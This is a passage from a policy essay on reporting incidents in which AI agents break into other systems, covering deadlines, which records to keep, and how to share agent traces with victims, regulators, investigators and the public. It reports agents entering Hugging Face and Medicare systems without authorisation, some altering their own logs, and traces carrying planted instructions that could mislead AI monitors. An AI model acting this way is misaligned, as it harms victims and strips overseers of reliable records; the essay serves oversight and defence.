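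Any rule would also have to cover models that are not on sale, because several of the most serious cases happened during tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended a mandatory federal scheme for incidents after deployment, which was a natural place to start in March 2025, a year before those cases.

### Four companies and one agent

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the July case, so it was clear which company should report. In an ordinary commercial case, this could be much less clear. Suppose a bank builds a customer service agent on a model it rents from a developer. The bank hires a contractor to test how the agent handles problems, and the contractor runs the test on a cloud company's machines. During the test, the agent gets into a payroll firm's server.

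The bank may know only that it ordered a test. The contractor is the operator, and has the instructions and the harness log. The developer may have the text that passed through its service, and is the only company that can check whether the model has done the same thing for other customers. The cloud host has network records and may be the first to hear from the payroll firm, whose logs show one of the host's network addresses.

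Under either House bill, only the developer would have to report, although it may know nothing about the event. Moran's bill extends the duty to a company that modifies a model enough to cross the department's threshold, but not to a bank that merely connects a rented model to its own software. The SAFE draft extends it to all four kinds of member, including cloud providers. This is more realistic, though each kind might assume that another had already reported.

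The contractor should notify the payroll firm, because the contractor can say which server the agent entered and when. The developer is better placed to report to the government, since officials mainly need to know whether the fault lies in a model that thousands of others are using. For this to work, the contractor must tell the bank and the developer. The cloud host need only forward the payroll firm's complaint to the customer using that address, which it could do without reading anybody's data. If the contractor had downloaded an open-weight model, the contractor's duty would be the only one left.

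Companies also need deadlines for notifying each other. Suppose the contractor takes a week to tell the bank, and the bank takes a week to tell the developer. The developer's reporting period would start on day 14, so it could report on day 17 under the FRONTIER Act or day 21 under Moran's bill without anyone missing a legal deadline. If each company had to pass the news on within 24 hours, the report would be due by day 5 or day 9.

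The question of who should report has already come up over Anthropic's tests, which ran in an environment that another company, Irregular, supplied. The federal guidance recommends that organisations create channels through which affected outsiders can report to them. Companies that host or test agents for others could also use such channels, and contracts could require them before any law does.

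### When the clock should start

A 72-hour deadline can mean very different things depending on when it starts. Here are the possible dates for the Hugging Face breach.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | 72-hour deadline | Seven-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning: staff see agents misusing an internal server | 27 June | 30 June | 4 July |
| First recorded action against Hugging Face | 9 July | 12 July | 16 July |
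| Monitoring tool flags odd activity | 19 July | 22 July | 26 July |
| Responders find Hugging Face credentials | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report | 26 August | 29 August | 2 September |

Both House bills start the reporting clock when a company reasonably believes a reportable event has occurred, which in the July case would have been 20 July. Starting it at the event itself would be unfair, because a company cannot report what it does not know. Waiting for a finished analysis would be worse, because the company controls how long that takes.

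Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the 72-hour reporting period under CIRCIA, the law on critical infrastructure, can start before a forensic investigation is finished. The company does need some factual basis for believing that a reportable incident has occurred. The article also warns that organisations lose hours in a crisis deciding who has the authority to make that judgement. A laboratory can settle this in advance by naming one person, with a deputy for weekends.

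The two House bills start the reporting clock at different points. Under Moran's bill, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, so the developer must have formed the belief. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts once the developer has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", even if nobody drew the conclusion. A regulator could argue that the FRONTIER Act's clock had started with the early warning of 27 June, and that OpenAI should have reported nine days before the agents first acted against Hugging Face. The regulator would still have to prove that what staff saw was already a loss of control, which would be hard. Even so, the FRONTIER Act's wording gives companies more reason than Moran's to take such alerts seriously.

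Neither version helps much if detection takes weeks, as it did with the Medicare break-in, and a company that never searched its old runs would still meet every deadline.

The remedy is a separate duty to look for incidents, which could require operators to review, within 30 days, the records of any run in which an agent had a route to the internet. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to find the break-in by 19 July and give notice by 22 July, on day 33 instead of day 83. The affected supplier, hospital or agency would then probably still have its access logs.

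It is uncertain how much work such reviews take. Anthropic identified its three incidents within a day of starting to search 141,006 runs, which suggests that reviews can be quick when reviewers know what they are looking for. But OpenAI had billions of runs to search, and a small business has no security team to do it. A sensible rule would therefore begin with developers and professional testers, who run the most capable agents with the fewest safeguards. The wholesaler could rely on automatic alerts, such as one for any login it had not approved.

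Reports should also give the dates of the incident and its discovery, so that officials can see how long the company took to notice and tell slow detection from slow disclosure. Moran's bill asks for the date of discovery, and the FRONTIER Act asks for the date of the incident.

### Early reports and accurate ones

Early accounts of these attacks have often been wrong. Hugging Face at first suspected an outsider, and METR and Redwood Research later revised OpenAI's July explanation of what its agents were trying to do. If the law had required only one report, due within seven days, the official record would contain only the July explanation.

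Companies can also use the need for accuracy to justify delay, as OpenAI did over the Medicare break-in. Early mistakes have mostly been about who was responsible and why, but victims usually need simpler facts first, namely which system was broken into, on what date, and with which password.

Arnold and Llerena argue that only a small group of severe events needs a rapid report, and that many others, including some like the Hugging Face breach, could have more relaxed deadlines. They are probably right about reports to government. It is hard to see what the Commerce Department would have done differently on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. But their argument does not apply to victims, because a stolen password remains dangerous until somebody changes it. A rule could require the company to notify the victim within a day and the government within several days, without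 requiring two long documents.

Staged reports allow for both needs, and the proposals divide the stages differently. Moran's bill requires supplementary reports as material information becomes available. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report "as necessary", which gives the company more discretion. Neither sets a date for a final account, so a company could keep its investigation open indefinitely. The SAFE draft is better because it calls for a preliminary public report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on remedies within 90. Counted from 20 July, those deadlines would have been 19 August and 18 October. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, a week after the first deadline, so 30 days looks demanding but achievable even for an unusually complicated case.

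Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 30-day report is subject to security conditions. These conditions are necessary because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help the next attacker, but they should not delay the whole report. A company can publish the date, the kind of system and the model involved on time, and add the method once the affected organisations have fixed the flaw.

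## Which records should be shared, and with whom?

Reporting deadlines achieve little if the records no longer exist when someone asks for them. OpenAI could identify the Medicare break-in 54 days later because it still had records of its past training and test runs. A rule on sharing must therefore first specify which records operators have to keep.

### What to keep

The fifth of ten voluntary practices in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers evidence. According to National Law Review, organisations that train or evaluate agents should preserve the model's weights and checkpoints, the environment the agents ran in, sandbox and network logs, and any actions or tool calls that the system rejected. They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote.

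Rejected calls are easy to overlook, but they can change how a run is interpreted. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the furniture wholesaler, the browser had rejected nine attempts at the supplier's password form before a tenth got through. A log of only the successful calls would show one login, which could pass for a mistake, while the full log would show that the agent kept trying after nine rejections.

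Under the fifth practice, humans should also verify the key facts, and models from outside the suspect model's family should cross-check them. In July, METR and Redwood Research relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack that the same model had helped carry out.

According to National Law Review, operators need to preserve weights, environments and network logs only as far as an investigation requires. That limit is sensible for weight checkpoints, which are large and don't need to be frozen until something has gone wrong. It is less sensible for network logs, because operators often learn of an incident weeks later, when a routine clean-up may already have deleted them.

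The opinion piece in TechRadar identifies another gap. The agencies name four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but leave out identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. Identity records are a good check on the agent's trace because the agent does not write them. The piece also notes that none of this year's victims was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit, although the guidance is mainly for organisations that do. For ordinary businesses, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests a simpler minimum that includes an agent's prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to the company's document store.

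Two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want NIST to write fuller standards. Their Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 9 September, would give NIST a year from enactment to publish standards for deploying agents securely. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs. The inventory matters because a company cannot keep traces of agents it does not know it has. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, the standards would also explain how to verify who built and who operates each agent.

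The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build them into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill could therefore reach many companies through their contracts. Neither Sabin's article nor the release mentions how long companies would have to keep a log, or whether they would have to show it to anyone after an attack. Like the other House bills, this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Separately, NIST is considering changes to its guidance on managing logs, but MeriTalk reports that the agency's road map sets no deadlines.

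### How long, and at what cost

Once its postponed duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. It does not specify which fields the logs must contain, and most of the agents in this year's incidents would fall outside the rule.

Six months is still a useful benchmark for keeping records. Unlike the usual 90 days, it would have covered every known delay in discovering an incident from 2026. But known delays come only from incidents that were found, so a year would leave more room for slower discoveries. Once an operator knows of an incident, it should keep the relevant records for longer, and the two years that CISA proposed for critical infrastructure seem reasonable.

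Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although good figures are scarce. Plain text takes about four bytes per token, and cloud storage costs very roughly two cents per gigabyte a month.

| What the company stores | Assumed size | Cost of keeping it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's daily runs | 50 kilobytes each, 18 megabytes in all | Less than one cent |
| The 1,300 transcripts that the July investigators received | 5 million tokens each, 26 gigabytes in all | About $6 |
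| One checkpoint of a very large model | A trillion numbers of two bytes each, 2,000 gigabytes | About $480 |
| A billion short runs | 100 kilobytes each, 100,000 gigabytes in all | About $24,000 |
| A billion long runs | 20 megabytes each, 20 million gigabytes in all | About $4.8 million |

Screenshots would raise these figures considerably. An agent that saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at each of 1,000 steps produces 500 megabytes, 25 times as much data as the text of a long run. Searching and securing the logs will also cost more than storing them. Even so, a company with the money to run a billion long tasks can afford to keep the records.

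Privacy is a harder limit. Prompts and tool results can contain customers' names, medical details or business plans, and European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents identified this tension between keeping evidence and protecting the private information in it. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile new practices for keeping evidence with their deletion schedules before an incident happens. One compromise would be to delete customers' text after six months but keep a list of tool calls, with times and destinations, for two years. That list would show that an agent had entered a supplier's system, but not why.

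### What 23 experts would record

Keeping every log is of little help if the logs never captured the important facts. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose a list of what to record when somebody breaches an agent's security. Two of the paper's 25 authors edited it, using input from 23 experts in universities and industry, who appear to be the other authors. The experts contributed within their own fields, and according to the paper, authorship does not mean endorsing every part. The paper describes no questionnaire or vote and does not report how many experts supported each item. The list is best read as advice from well-placed specialists, some of them at Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, rather than as a measure of what experts in general think.

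The list has 17 elements in three groups. The last column applies them to the wholesaler's agent.

| Group | Elements to record | What they would add to the wholesaler's trace |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its path | Messages with the user; reasoning; source and version of outside data; everything read and written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy actually used | A copy of the supplier's document as the agent saw it, and the fact that nobody reviewed its steps |
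| What the agent can do | Limits on what it should trust; available tools; tools used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; the agent's identity; chain of delegation; access tokens | Whether the browser was supposed to log in anywhere, and whose account the agent ran under |
| Its parts and how they work together | Planned structure; structure during the incident; coordination protocols; messages between agents | Nothing, because only one agent took part |

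Pustozerova and colleagues repeatedly distinguish what the design allowed from what the agent did. A reader needs to know both to tell a person's mistake from a model's. If the wholesaler had given its browser permission to log in anywhere, the login would look much more like the wholesaler's fault.

The experts also describe a "semantic gap" between raw events and their meaning. A browser may record only that the agent clicked at a certain point on the screen, but an investigator needs to know that it pressed the button marked "sign in". Somebody has to add that meaning while the page still exists, because the supplier may redesign it before anyone investigates.

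The list includes access tokens, which work like passwords, so a log that records them in full would be worth stealing. The harness could instead store a short label for each token, so that a reader could follow the token through the trace but not use it. The list also has no separate entry for the exact model and version, which most companies have left out of their public accounts. An incident report needs that entry so that officials can connect incidents at different companies.

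The paper concerns agents that attackers have compromised, for example by planting instructions on a web page. It suggests that the same description of the agent could be used when an agent itself causes the harm, and cites this year's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The description is probably incomplete for those cases, because it leaves out how the developer trained the model.

### The affected party

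Under the eighth practice in the federal guidance, operators should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. They should also pass on lessons to the other companies involved, such as the model's developer and the supplier of a test environment.

Responders need to know which machine the agent entered, which password it used, what it took and whether it can come back. A summary can answer these questions, but only as well as its author understood the incident. The exact times and requests in a trace let responders compare it with their own logs and find what the operator missed. This is very useful to a victim, because the operator cannot see what happened on the victim's systems and may not know that its own trace has gaps.

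The full trace would usually give the victim too much. The wholesaler's trace covers ten suppliers, and nine of them would not want a competitor to see their prices. An extract would be better, but it has to include more than the steps inside the victim's own system. The July agents left Hugging Face credentials with another company, and an extract limited to steps inside Hugging Face would have omitted that. A workable rule would cover every step that touched the victim's systems or data, including after the data left those systems.

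The makers of any software that the agent exploited need a different extract, one that shows exactly how the flaw works so that they can fix it. Until they have fixed it, hardly anyone else should see that part of the trace. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention a White House clearing house called Gold Eagle for coordinating work on security problems that AI discovers. It might be a suitable channel for passing on these extracts, since an operator may not know whom to contact at each software maker.

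### Government agencies

To compare reports from many companies, an agency needs the same facts from each. PubK, a publisher on government contracting, summarises the ten items that CISA requests when a company volunteers information about a cyber event. They include the date, the place, the type of activity, a narrative, the severity and who else knows. The list does not include whether an AI agent was responsible, which model it ran on or what its instructions were. A company could complete the list for the Hugging Face breach without mentioning AI, though it could choose to do so in the narrative.

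Standards bodies are working on a better form for reporting AI incidents. ISO/IEC 25870 is a planned international standard on the data elements of these reports. According to slides published by NIST, its drafters have compared reporting systems for software flaws, medical devices and consumer products, as well as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

The ninth practice in the federal guidance recommends that companies, after meeting their legal duties, voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review says these reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems the agent compromised. Tick boxes cannot capture an explanation, so the agency needs at least the passages of the agent's reasoning that support it. NIST cannot fine anyone, and Wei and Heim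 found that companies tend to trust such agencies more than they trust regulators.

With a full trace, an agency's specialists could check a company's explanation and search for the same behaviour in other companies' incidents. But an agency that collected every company's traces would struggle to read them, and would be a tempting target for spies, who could get working attack methods against many systems from one break-in. It would be better if companies submitted a short form and supporting excerpts in every case, and the agency could demand the rest when the answers looked incomplete, as the European Commission already can.

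### Independent investigators

Investigators who must determine why an incident happened need access to more of the records than anyone else. In the July inquiry, the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack, and a random sample showed how much OpenAI's first selections of transcripts had left out. A summary written by the company would have shown neither the reasoning nor the omissions.

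An investigator's right to choose which records to read matters as much as the number of records shared. An investigator who receives 10,000 pages chosen by the company may learn less than one who can choose 500 pages from the whole collection.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. An investigator who wants to reproduce an incident needs everything the agent could read, including its memory and the outside documents as they stood at the time, while an investigator giving evidence in court needs proof that nobody altered the record and an account of who held it. A company that prepares for only one purpose may have records that are useless for the other.

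### Industry exchanges

Companies can also warn each other in confidence. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum describes a channel through which its members share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. It treats reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, and sharing as a continuing exchange in which all participants give and receive information. It advises against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This advice protects the Forum's members, but it has some merit, because engineers will say less to each other if any remark might oblige someone to notify a regulator.

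Other exchanges already exist. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by the non-profit MITRE for confidential reports of attacks involving AI. Another presentation published by NIST counts roughly 19 information-sharing centres (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry such as banking or energy. A company whose agent attacked a hospital should probably tell both the AI industry's exchange and the hospitals' one, since AI developers can change the agents and hospitals can check their logs for signs of the same attack.

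Members of an exchange want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. A full trace would help them find out, but it would also show competitors how a company instructs and trains its models. A written summary would protect the company but leave other developers unable to test anything. The company could instead share a working copy of the situation, such as a failing price page alongside a document containing a dummy password. Every member could then run its own model in the copy and see what it does. The federal guidance already recommends replaying an incident before restarting agents, to confirm that the improved controls would have caught it. A company that follows this advice will have built most of the copy already.

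Security teams can also use an existing system, the Traffic Light Protocol, to limit how far such material travels. A sender marks a document red for named recipients only, amber for the recipient's organisation, green for a wider professional community, or clear for everyone. NIST, NSA and CISA marked their October guidance clear. A company could label parts of a trace differently, although the labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own.

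### The public

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the tenth practice is that organisations should publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. The words "where appropriate" leave the decision with the company.

Most people want to know what happened, whether it affected them and what the company has changed, which the company can explain in a page of plain prose. ClearanceJobs reports that CISA, the FBI and foreign partners advise technology companies that have suffered outages to begin with a factual summary written for each audience and to avoid public relations spin. The same advice would suit a company whose agent had broken into somebody's system.

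A public release would also reach researchers, whom Clément Delangue had in mind when he asked OpenAI to release its traces. They could use the full record to test OpenAI's explanation and METR's, check the figures on motives that the investigators had no time to verify, and look for patterns that neither organization had considered. But criminals would get the traces at the same time, and the release could not be undone.

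### Sharing less than everything

The most familiar compromise is redaction, in which the company removes passwords, names and attack methods and shares the rest. Redacted traces are more useful if the company replaces each secret with a consistent label, such as "password A", so readers can still see that the agent found a password in one place and used it in another. At large scale, software has to do most of the redaction, and it will miss some secrets. If a set of traces contained 5,000 credentials and the software found 99 per cent, 50 would remain. A company can also hide embarrassing passages along with dangerous ones, so an outsider should compare at least a random sample of the redacted traces with the originals.

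With structured fields, the company instead answers fixed questions and sends no free text. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend this for standard reports, with categories broad enough that several incidents fall into each. A report about "a manufacturer" is safer than one about "a maker of oak tables in Leeds" because fewer readers can guess the company. But broad categories hide the differences that make a report useful, and the experts offer no formula for choosing how broad to make them.

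Even totals can leak information. Suppose an agency publishes the number of reports in each category but hides any category with fewer than five. A competitor could submit four fake reports about attacks on timber merchants. If the agency then published a total of five for that category, the competitor would know that exactly one real company had reported such an attack, and might guess which one. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation. Checking who sends each report would make it harder.

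The experts also warn that:

- an attacker could deliberately cause a reportable incident at a rival, so that the rival's secrets end up in the report;
- an attacker who knows what reports contain could design an attack that leaves no mark in those fields;
- a compromised agent could alter its own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July;
- somebody could hide stolen information inside a long report, where few people would notice it;
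- if an AI agent writes or reads the reports, an attacker could exploit it to extract or insert information.

The last risk, that a trace may contain text an attacker planted to mislead an AI model, deserves more attention than it usually gets. An agency that feeds such a trace to its own AI assistant could have that assistant misled too. National Law Review notes that organisations should treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor. Agencies and investigators should treat the traces they receive the same way, and read them on a system that holds nothing else of value.

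Pustozerova and colleagues present these warnings as open research questions and don't estimate how likely the problems are. The warnings seem a better argument for separating what a company logs from what it discloses than for logging less.

Supervised reading lets outsiders see almost everything while the records stay on the company's premises and under its control. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI, with the access and limits described earlier. But readers have little time, and the company influences what they may take away. Readers also cannot easily cross-check with another developer's commercial model. The company could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines under the investigators' control, so that no records leave the premises. Such a model might miss more than the best commercial ones, but using it would avoid having the company's model review its own conduct.

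Escrow means leaving a sealed copy with a third party, which releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers already use it to obtain a supplier's source code if the supplier goes out of business. After an incident, a developer could encrypt its traces, deposit them with an auditor, and give the key to a court or an investigating board, so that neither the auditor nor the key holder could read the traces alone. Escrow protects evidence from deletion before anyone has settled who may see it. It seems untried for agent traces, and it would work only if the developer had to deposit them quickly, before anyone had time to alter them.

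Delayed publication suits attack methods, which a company could release with little risk once the affected organisations have fixed the flaw. But a customer's medical history is just as private after a delay, and a company's training methods may stay valuable for years. The company therefore needs to redact records as well as delay them, and it should announce the publication date in advance so that people notice if it misses the date.

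### One trace and five readers

The wholesaler's trace records the agent signing in to a supplier's order system with a password it had found. The supplier's log also shows a later visit that is missing from the trace.

| Recipient | What it receives | How the login appears | Question it can then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's responders | Within a day, all seven steps with exact times, without the names of the other nine suppliers | "06:03:48, signed in to your order system with the password in your staff notes" | Which password must we change, and does the trace explain everything in our log? |
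| A government agency | Within a few days, a form with the dates of the event and its discovery, the model and version, and the agent's line of reasoning about the password | "Entry by valid password; no instruction to log in" | Have other users of this model reported the same behaviour? |
| An independent investigator | The whole trace, the harness log and settings, the developer's copy of the reasoning, and the supplier's log | The original tool call and the response to it, with the password replaced by a label | Did a person, the software or the model go wrong? |
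| An industry exchange | A working copy of the situation, with invented companies and a dummy password | A test that records whether a model uses the password | Would our own agent do this, and would our monitoring notice? |
| The public | After the supplier has changed the password, a short account; a redacted trace some months later | "The agent signed in with a password it had found online" | What went wrong, and how quickly did the company act? |

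The later visit shows why the supplier needs the steps themselves. If the wholesaler had written only that its agent signed in on Tuesday morning, the supplier would probably have attributed both visits to the agent and stopped investigating. With exact times, it can see that the trace covers only the first visit, and it can look into the second.

The agency cannot settle the questions about the second visit from its form, but unlike the supplier, it can ask the developer to change the model if twenty operators of that model have reported an agent using a password it found. The investigator could settle most of the remaining questions, but nobody would send one over a single stray login. Small cases will therefore end with the notice and the form, and the wholesaler will keep the full trace in case somebody needs it later.

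The five versions also must not reveal too much when read together. A public account that gives the date and a redacted trace that mentions oak boards may each be harmless, but a competitor who reads both could work out which supplier had left a password online. One person at the wholesaler should therefore compare the versions before sending the later ones, without holding up the warning to the supplier.

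## What would disclosure cost companies, users and security?

Sharing traces has drawbacks even when each recipient gets only the part it needs. The company may lose trade secrets or supply evidence against itself. People whose words are in the trace lose some privacy, and attackers may learn from whatever becomes public. Companies often raise these objections together, but they need different remedies. For example, confidential filing protects trade secrets but does little for a customer who never wanted the company to keep her messages.

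### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of a trace can qualify, but publishing it permanently ends the legal protection. The system prompt shows how a developer steers its model, the tool calls show how the harness divides up the work, and a trace from a test may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

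Reasoning traces are probably the most useful part to a rival, which can train its own model on them. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation, and it can take little text. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. With a simple method that made it reason for longer, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. Their starting model was already strong, so 1,000 examples may not be enough to copy a leading model from a weaker start.

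OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since September 2024, when its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Willison takes this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on the reasoning. OpenAI also wanted to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning, and did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies.

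Rivals seem to want this material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The law and policy site Just Security adds that the laboratories were after Claude's reasoning and agent behaviour, and that OpenAI and Google described similar campaigns the same month. These claims come from the American companies, which have an interest in how the public sees their Chinese competitors.

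Publishing the 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research received after the July attack on Hugging Face might have given rivals about a fifth as much text as the 16 million exchanges in the alleged campaign. This assumes an average of 5 million tokens per transcript, or 6.5 billion in total, and 2,000 tokens per exchange, or 32 billion in total. Both averages are guesses, and much of an agent's transcript is output from its tools rather than text the model wrote. Most of the text would have been about breaking into computers, so it might also have helped rivals train models to do that.

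This is a good argument against publishing whole traces from a large incident, but a much weaker one against giving them to regulators or investigators, who don't build competing models. The state AI laws already keep incident reports from the public, but they differ on how seriously officials must take the risk to trade secrets when passing a report on. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk, according to the copy of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack. New York's may consider it at their discretion, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That discretion matters little for a one-paragraph report, but a law that required traces would need California's wording or stricter wording.

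New York's redaction rule would also suit traces. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it must publish, but it has to describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years. If the rule covered traces, an official could later check whether a company had labeled a passage a trade secret only because it was embarrassing.

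The US Constitution also limits disclosure laws. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that if the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed pesticide data that Monsanto had filed under a legal promise of confidentiality, this could amount to taking the company's property, and the government would then owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data it filed after the law had warned of possible disclosure. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. A law requiring confidential filing therefore looks fairly safe, while one requiring companies to publish system prompts would invite a lawsuit with an uncertain result.

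Confidential filing also depends on the agency's security. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system in which chemical plants had filed their security plans. CISA found no sign that they had copied anything, but the breach is another reason for an agency to ask for a form and excerpts first, and to request the full trace only when it needs one.

### Other people's data

A trace can contain the private information of the operator's users, whose prompts and files the agent worked on, and of the people whose data the agent took. Neither group had a say in the disclosure. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, the models reached a real company's database. If the trace recorded the results of their queries, everyone who receives the full trace also receives that data.

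European law both requires and restricts the keeping of such records. Article 32 of the GDPR obliges organisations to secure personal data, which in practice often means keeping logs. Article 5 tells them to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it once they no longer need it. A company that logs for security usually relies on having a "legitimate interest". European regulators accept network security as one, but they expect a written assessment in three steps:

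1. The company identifies a real and lawful interest, such as detecting break-ins.
2. It shows that it needs this particular data to serve that interest.
3. It weighs the interest against the rights of the people in the logs.

A company can do all this honestly and still not know whether a regulator will agree with its answer to the third step.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, creates a similar difficulty because it generally requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to use and share only the minimum patient information necessary for a purpose. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, gives the example of a hospital agent that helps process insurance claims. The hospital needs the agent's tool calls and reasoning to find out whether somebody has planted instructions for it, but both may be full of patients'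 details.

A compulsory rule would remove some of this doubt. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule does not apply to disclosures that another law requires, whereas a hospital that shared a trace voluntarily through an industry scheme would have to judge for itself how much was necessary. The GDPR also allows companies to process data when EU or member-state law obliges them to. An American reporting law would not count, so a developer with European users could face objections in Europe to sending a trace that American law required.

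Contracts also restrict logging. ICLE describes a software provider whose agent works for many customers, each with its own limits on how long the provider may keep data and who may see it. If one customer required deletion after 30 days and the agent's misbehaviour came to light after 54, as it did in the Medicare case, the provider would already have deleted that customer's records. A developer with a zero-retention contract, which bars it from keeping any of a customer's text, would have nothing to look up.

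Customers have good reason to ask for zero-retention terms, because a court can order a company to hand over data it has kept, even if the company promised to use that data only for security. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

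A partial solution is for the operator to keep the trace when the developer does not. The operator then controls its own data, and an investigator knows whom to ask. This fails if the operator also keeps nothing, so a contract that frees the developer from storing text should state who keeps the tool calls. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their definition of a security incident covers planted instructions and misaligned behaviour. It says companies and providers will likely negotiate how much the provider reveals, weighing disclosure against confidentiality and security.

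### Does the law already discourage logging?

In comments to NIST, ICLE argues that privacy law does harm before any incident occurs, by discouraging companies from keeping records. Securing an agent takes detailed records, but those records increase the amount of personal data the company holds and the resulting legal risk. ICLE calls this the "Telemetry Paradox", after the term for records that a system automatically produces about its own operation. Privacy laws rarely forbid this monitoring, but ICLE says companies cannot tell in advance how a regulator or court will classify it.

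Companies have a stronger incentive to avoid logging too much than too little, because excessive logging is a specific violation that somebody can sue over, while losses caused by missing logs are hard to trace back to them. The US Federal Trade Commission has pushed in both directions. It acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it ordered Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, to delete data it no longer needed. France's data protection regulator fined an Amazon warehouse business €32 million for monitoring its staff too closely, though a court later cut the fine to €15 million.

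A modest legal risk can change a company's decision to keep traces. Suppose, using invented figures, that the furniture wholesaler whose agent used a supplier's password faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an incident costing $200,000, and that full traces would halve that cost. Keeping them would save $2,000 a year on average, so logging is worthwhile if the software and storage cost $1,200. But if the wholesaler also spends $500 on legal advice and faces a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 privacy claim, which adds another $500 on average, logging costs $2,200 and is no longer worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the supplier, which would benefit most from the trace.

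ICLE has not shown how often this happens, and it gives no count of companies that switched off their agents' logs on legal advice. It cites research by Nicholas Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen, who found that moving from low to high uncertainty roughly halves how strongly firms' investment responds to demand in the first year, but that finding is about investment in general, not logging. ICLE also cites 27 large enforcement cases in Singapore, in which logging and monitoring were among the security controls that companies most often failed. Those failures could just as easily come from cost or carelessness as from fear of the law.

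ICLE proposes a fairly modest remedy, in which NIST would define which records security requires, sort them by how much they reveal, and suggest how long to keep each kind. Other agencies could then protect companies that followed the definitions. ICLE also suggests how to tell useful privacy rules from needless ones. A rule is probably needless if it blocks records with little detail, such as error codes, that mainly serve to detect break-ins, that few people can see, and that the company soon deletes. Useful rules stop a company from collecting far more than security requires or from reusing security logs to judge its employees' performance.

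By that test, a list of an agent's tool calls with times and destinations is easier to defend than prompts and reasoning, which are full of content. ICLE counts authentication tokens among the low-risk records, which is a mistake unless the harness masks them. It also regrets that reasoning traces may go unrecorded, although they are hard to defend by its own test.

### Evidence against the reporter

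A frank report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details are as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A lawyer suing OpenAI would probably ask first about the 27 June decision to let an earlier run continue.

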